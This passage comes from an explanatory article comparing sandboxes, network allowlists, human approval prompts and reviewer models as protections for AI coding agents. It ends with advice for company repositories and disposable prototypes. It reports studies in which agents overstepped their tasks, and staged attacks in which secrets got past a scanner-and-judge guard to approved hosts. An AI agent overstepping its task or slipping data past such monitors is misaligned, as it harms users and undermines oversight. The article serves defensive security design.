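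That conclusion depends on how dangerous it is to work without a sandbox. If the yearly chance of a theft with the sandbox off were 0.6% instead of 2%, the stricter list would remain better unless developers ran more than half their sessions without the sandbox. The formula also leaves out the developer's time. At half a minute per approval request, the six extra requests add three minutes to each session.

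Nobody has measured most of these quantities in ordinary use. Published tests measure how often staged attacks succeed, but not how often real developers lose data with or without a sandbox, or the average damage when they do. Which list is better depends on how much one more approval request changes *s*, and that is also unknown. The closest figure is from June, when a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode, but that mode leaves the sandbox on for anyone who has enabled it.

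The available figures give only a rough idea of how much of the network access agents need is covered by an allowlist. About 93% of the agent actions in OpenAI's example stayed inside the sandbox, but many of those didn't use the network. The standard solutions to the tasks in *Permission Denied* needed 30 different domains, and its allowlist contained nine of them. Coverage would probably be much higher if counted by requests instead of domains, because a few package registries receive most of the traffic. A team would learn more by running its own proxy in audit mode.

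### Which layer to rely on

Willison argues for fixed limits because a sandbox "doesn't depend on any model's judgment". In November, Willison wrote that the reviewer models in Claude Code and Codex appear to work well, and in August accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But the concern is the attacks that still get through, such as a theft hidden in a package's code.

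NVIDIA's security team also recommends enforced limits, with a person deciding on exceptions. It says sandboxed programs should need manual approval for any network connection not on a narrow allowlist, and a company denylist should override any approval. It adds that products should never save an approval, because an attacker could later exploit permission that the user gave for a good reason.

That last rule is hard to reconcile with what is known about approval fatigue. If the two new hosts in the earlier example each receive three connections, the developer has to answer six requests instead of two. NVIDIA recommends keeping the allowlist good enough that developers rarely have to approve connections manually. The advice is workable with 99% coverage, but with 80% developers would face the kind of long series of prompts in which Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

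Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance for how an agent should treat different kinds of action. Only 26 of their 140 rules specified a decision, and the other 114 required the agent to ask when the action came up. The agents then carried out 148 actions that overstepped their task, 133 of which users had approved. This isn't an approval rate, because the 148 exclude actions that users refused. The rules blocked less overreach than ordinary approval requests did. They covered kinds of action, not network hosts, but users could just as easily choose to be asked later about a host.

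Anthropic's argument for a reviewer model begins with the upkeep that a sandbox needs. The company wrote in March that anything requiring the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A reviewer model works from the first day without an allowlist. It can also stop harm that a network rule permits, such as deleting a colleague's branches on an approved code host. Garner Health says its company-wide process no longer depends on manually maintained command allowlists.

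Anthropic, however, presents the reviewer as an addition to the sandbox. Its May article on containment advises developers to restrict the agent's environment first and steer the model second, and a footnote calls auto mode one layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". Anthropic's documentation also says the reviewer is not an isolation boundary, though it doesn't require such a boundary for unattended work in auto mode.

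The two sides mostly agree on the best arrangement but differ on what the default should be. Claude Code defaults to a reviewer without a sandbox, while Codex defaults to a sandbox with the network off and a person to answer requests. Either is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode with no sandbox. Codex's default protects better against hidden code in a library, but Claude Code's is less likely to annoy people into turning it off.

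Using both layers can still leave a gap between them. In a follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa combined the OpenShell sandbox with a guard made up of a scanner and a judge model.

| Set-up | Harmful runs, out of valid attack runs | Harmless runs completed, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard only | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Sandbox only, no network | 0 of 12 | 2 |
| Both, no network | 0 of 9 | 2 |
| Both, with delivery to approved hosts | 2 of 7 | 4 |

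In the two harmful runs in the last row, the scanner found nothing suspicious, so the request never went to the judge model, and the program outside the sandbox delivered the secret. Errors in the judge model invalidated 12 of the 48 attack runs that used the guard or the sandbox, so the rows don't support a precise ranking. They do show that a second layer helps only with the requests it examines, a limitation Codex's reviewer shares.

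### A private company repository

If a repository contains a company's payment code, for example, a separate machine with full network access is the wrong choice, because the company wants to protect the code itself and the agent can't work without it.

If the tests can run offline, the safest option is to install the libraries first and then turn off network access, as Codex cloud does by default. A team that updates its libraries once a month can accept that a task will occasionally fail because it needs a new one.

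A team that can't should allow an internal package mirror, its own code host and the few outside services the project uses. A reviewer model can approve or reject new hosts, and a person can confirm the few actions that are hardest to undo, such as a push to the main branch. Blocking sites where anyone can post guards against some of the reviewer's mistakes. The code host accepts uploads, so the agent's token should work only for the repository in use.

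OpenAI's policy for its own staff follows much of this pattern and also deals with *s* directly. The company's managed settings permit only the two modes that keep the sandbox on, so employees can't switch to Full Access. This is the simplest way for a company to make a strict list worthwhile, but a frustrated developer can still use a different agent or paste code into a website.

### A throwaway prototype

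Full network access on a separate, disposable machine best suits a weekend prototype that uses invented data and public libraries. The developer doesn't yet know which services the prototype will need, so any allowlist would usually be wrong, and a thief would find nothing worth taking. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison describes getting "enormous value" from agents with as few restrictions as possible, though he is deeply concerned about the risks. Using a disposable machine keeps most of that value and removes the risk to the developer's own files.

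The developer can run the agent in bypass mode in a cloud session or a virtual machine, with no inner sandbox. If the prototype needs a paid service, a new key with a low spending limit caps the loss. Deleting the machine afterwards removes anything hostile that the agent installed.

Copying the finished code to the laptop and running it there can undo this, because any malicious library comes with it. So can keeping the prototype and later connecting it to a real customer database, because the machine then holds secrets and still has an open network. At that point the machine needs the same limits as the company repository.
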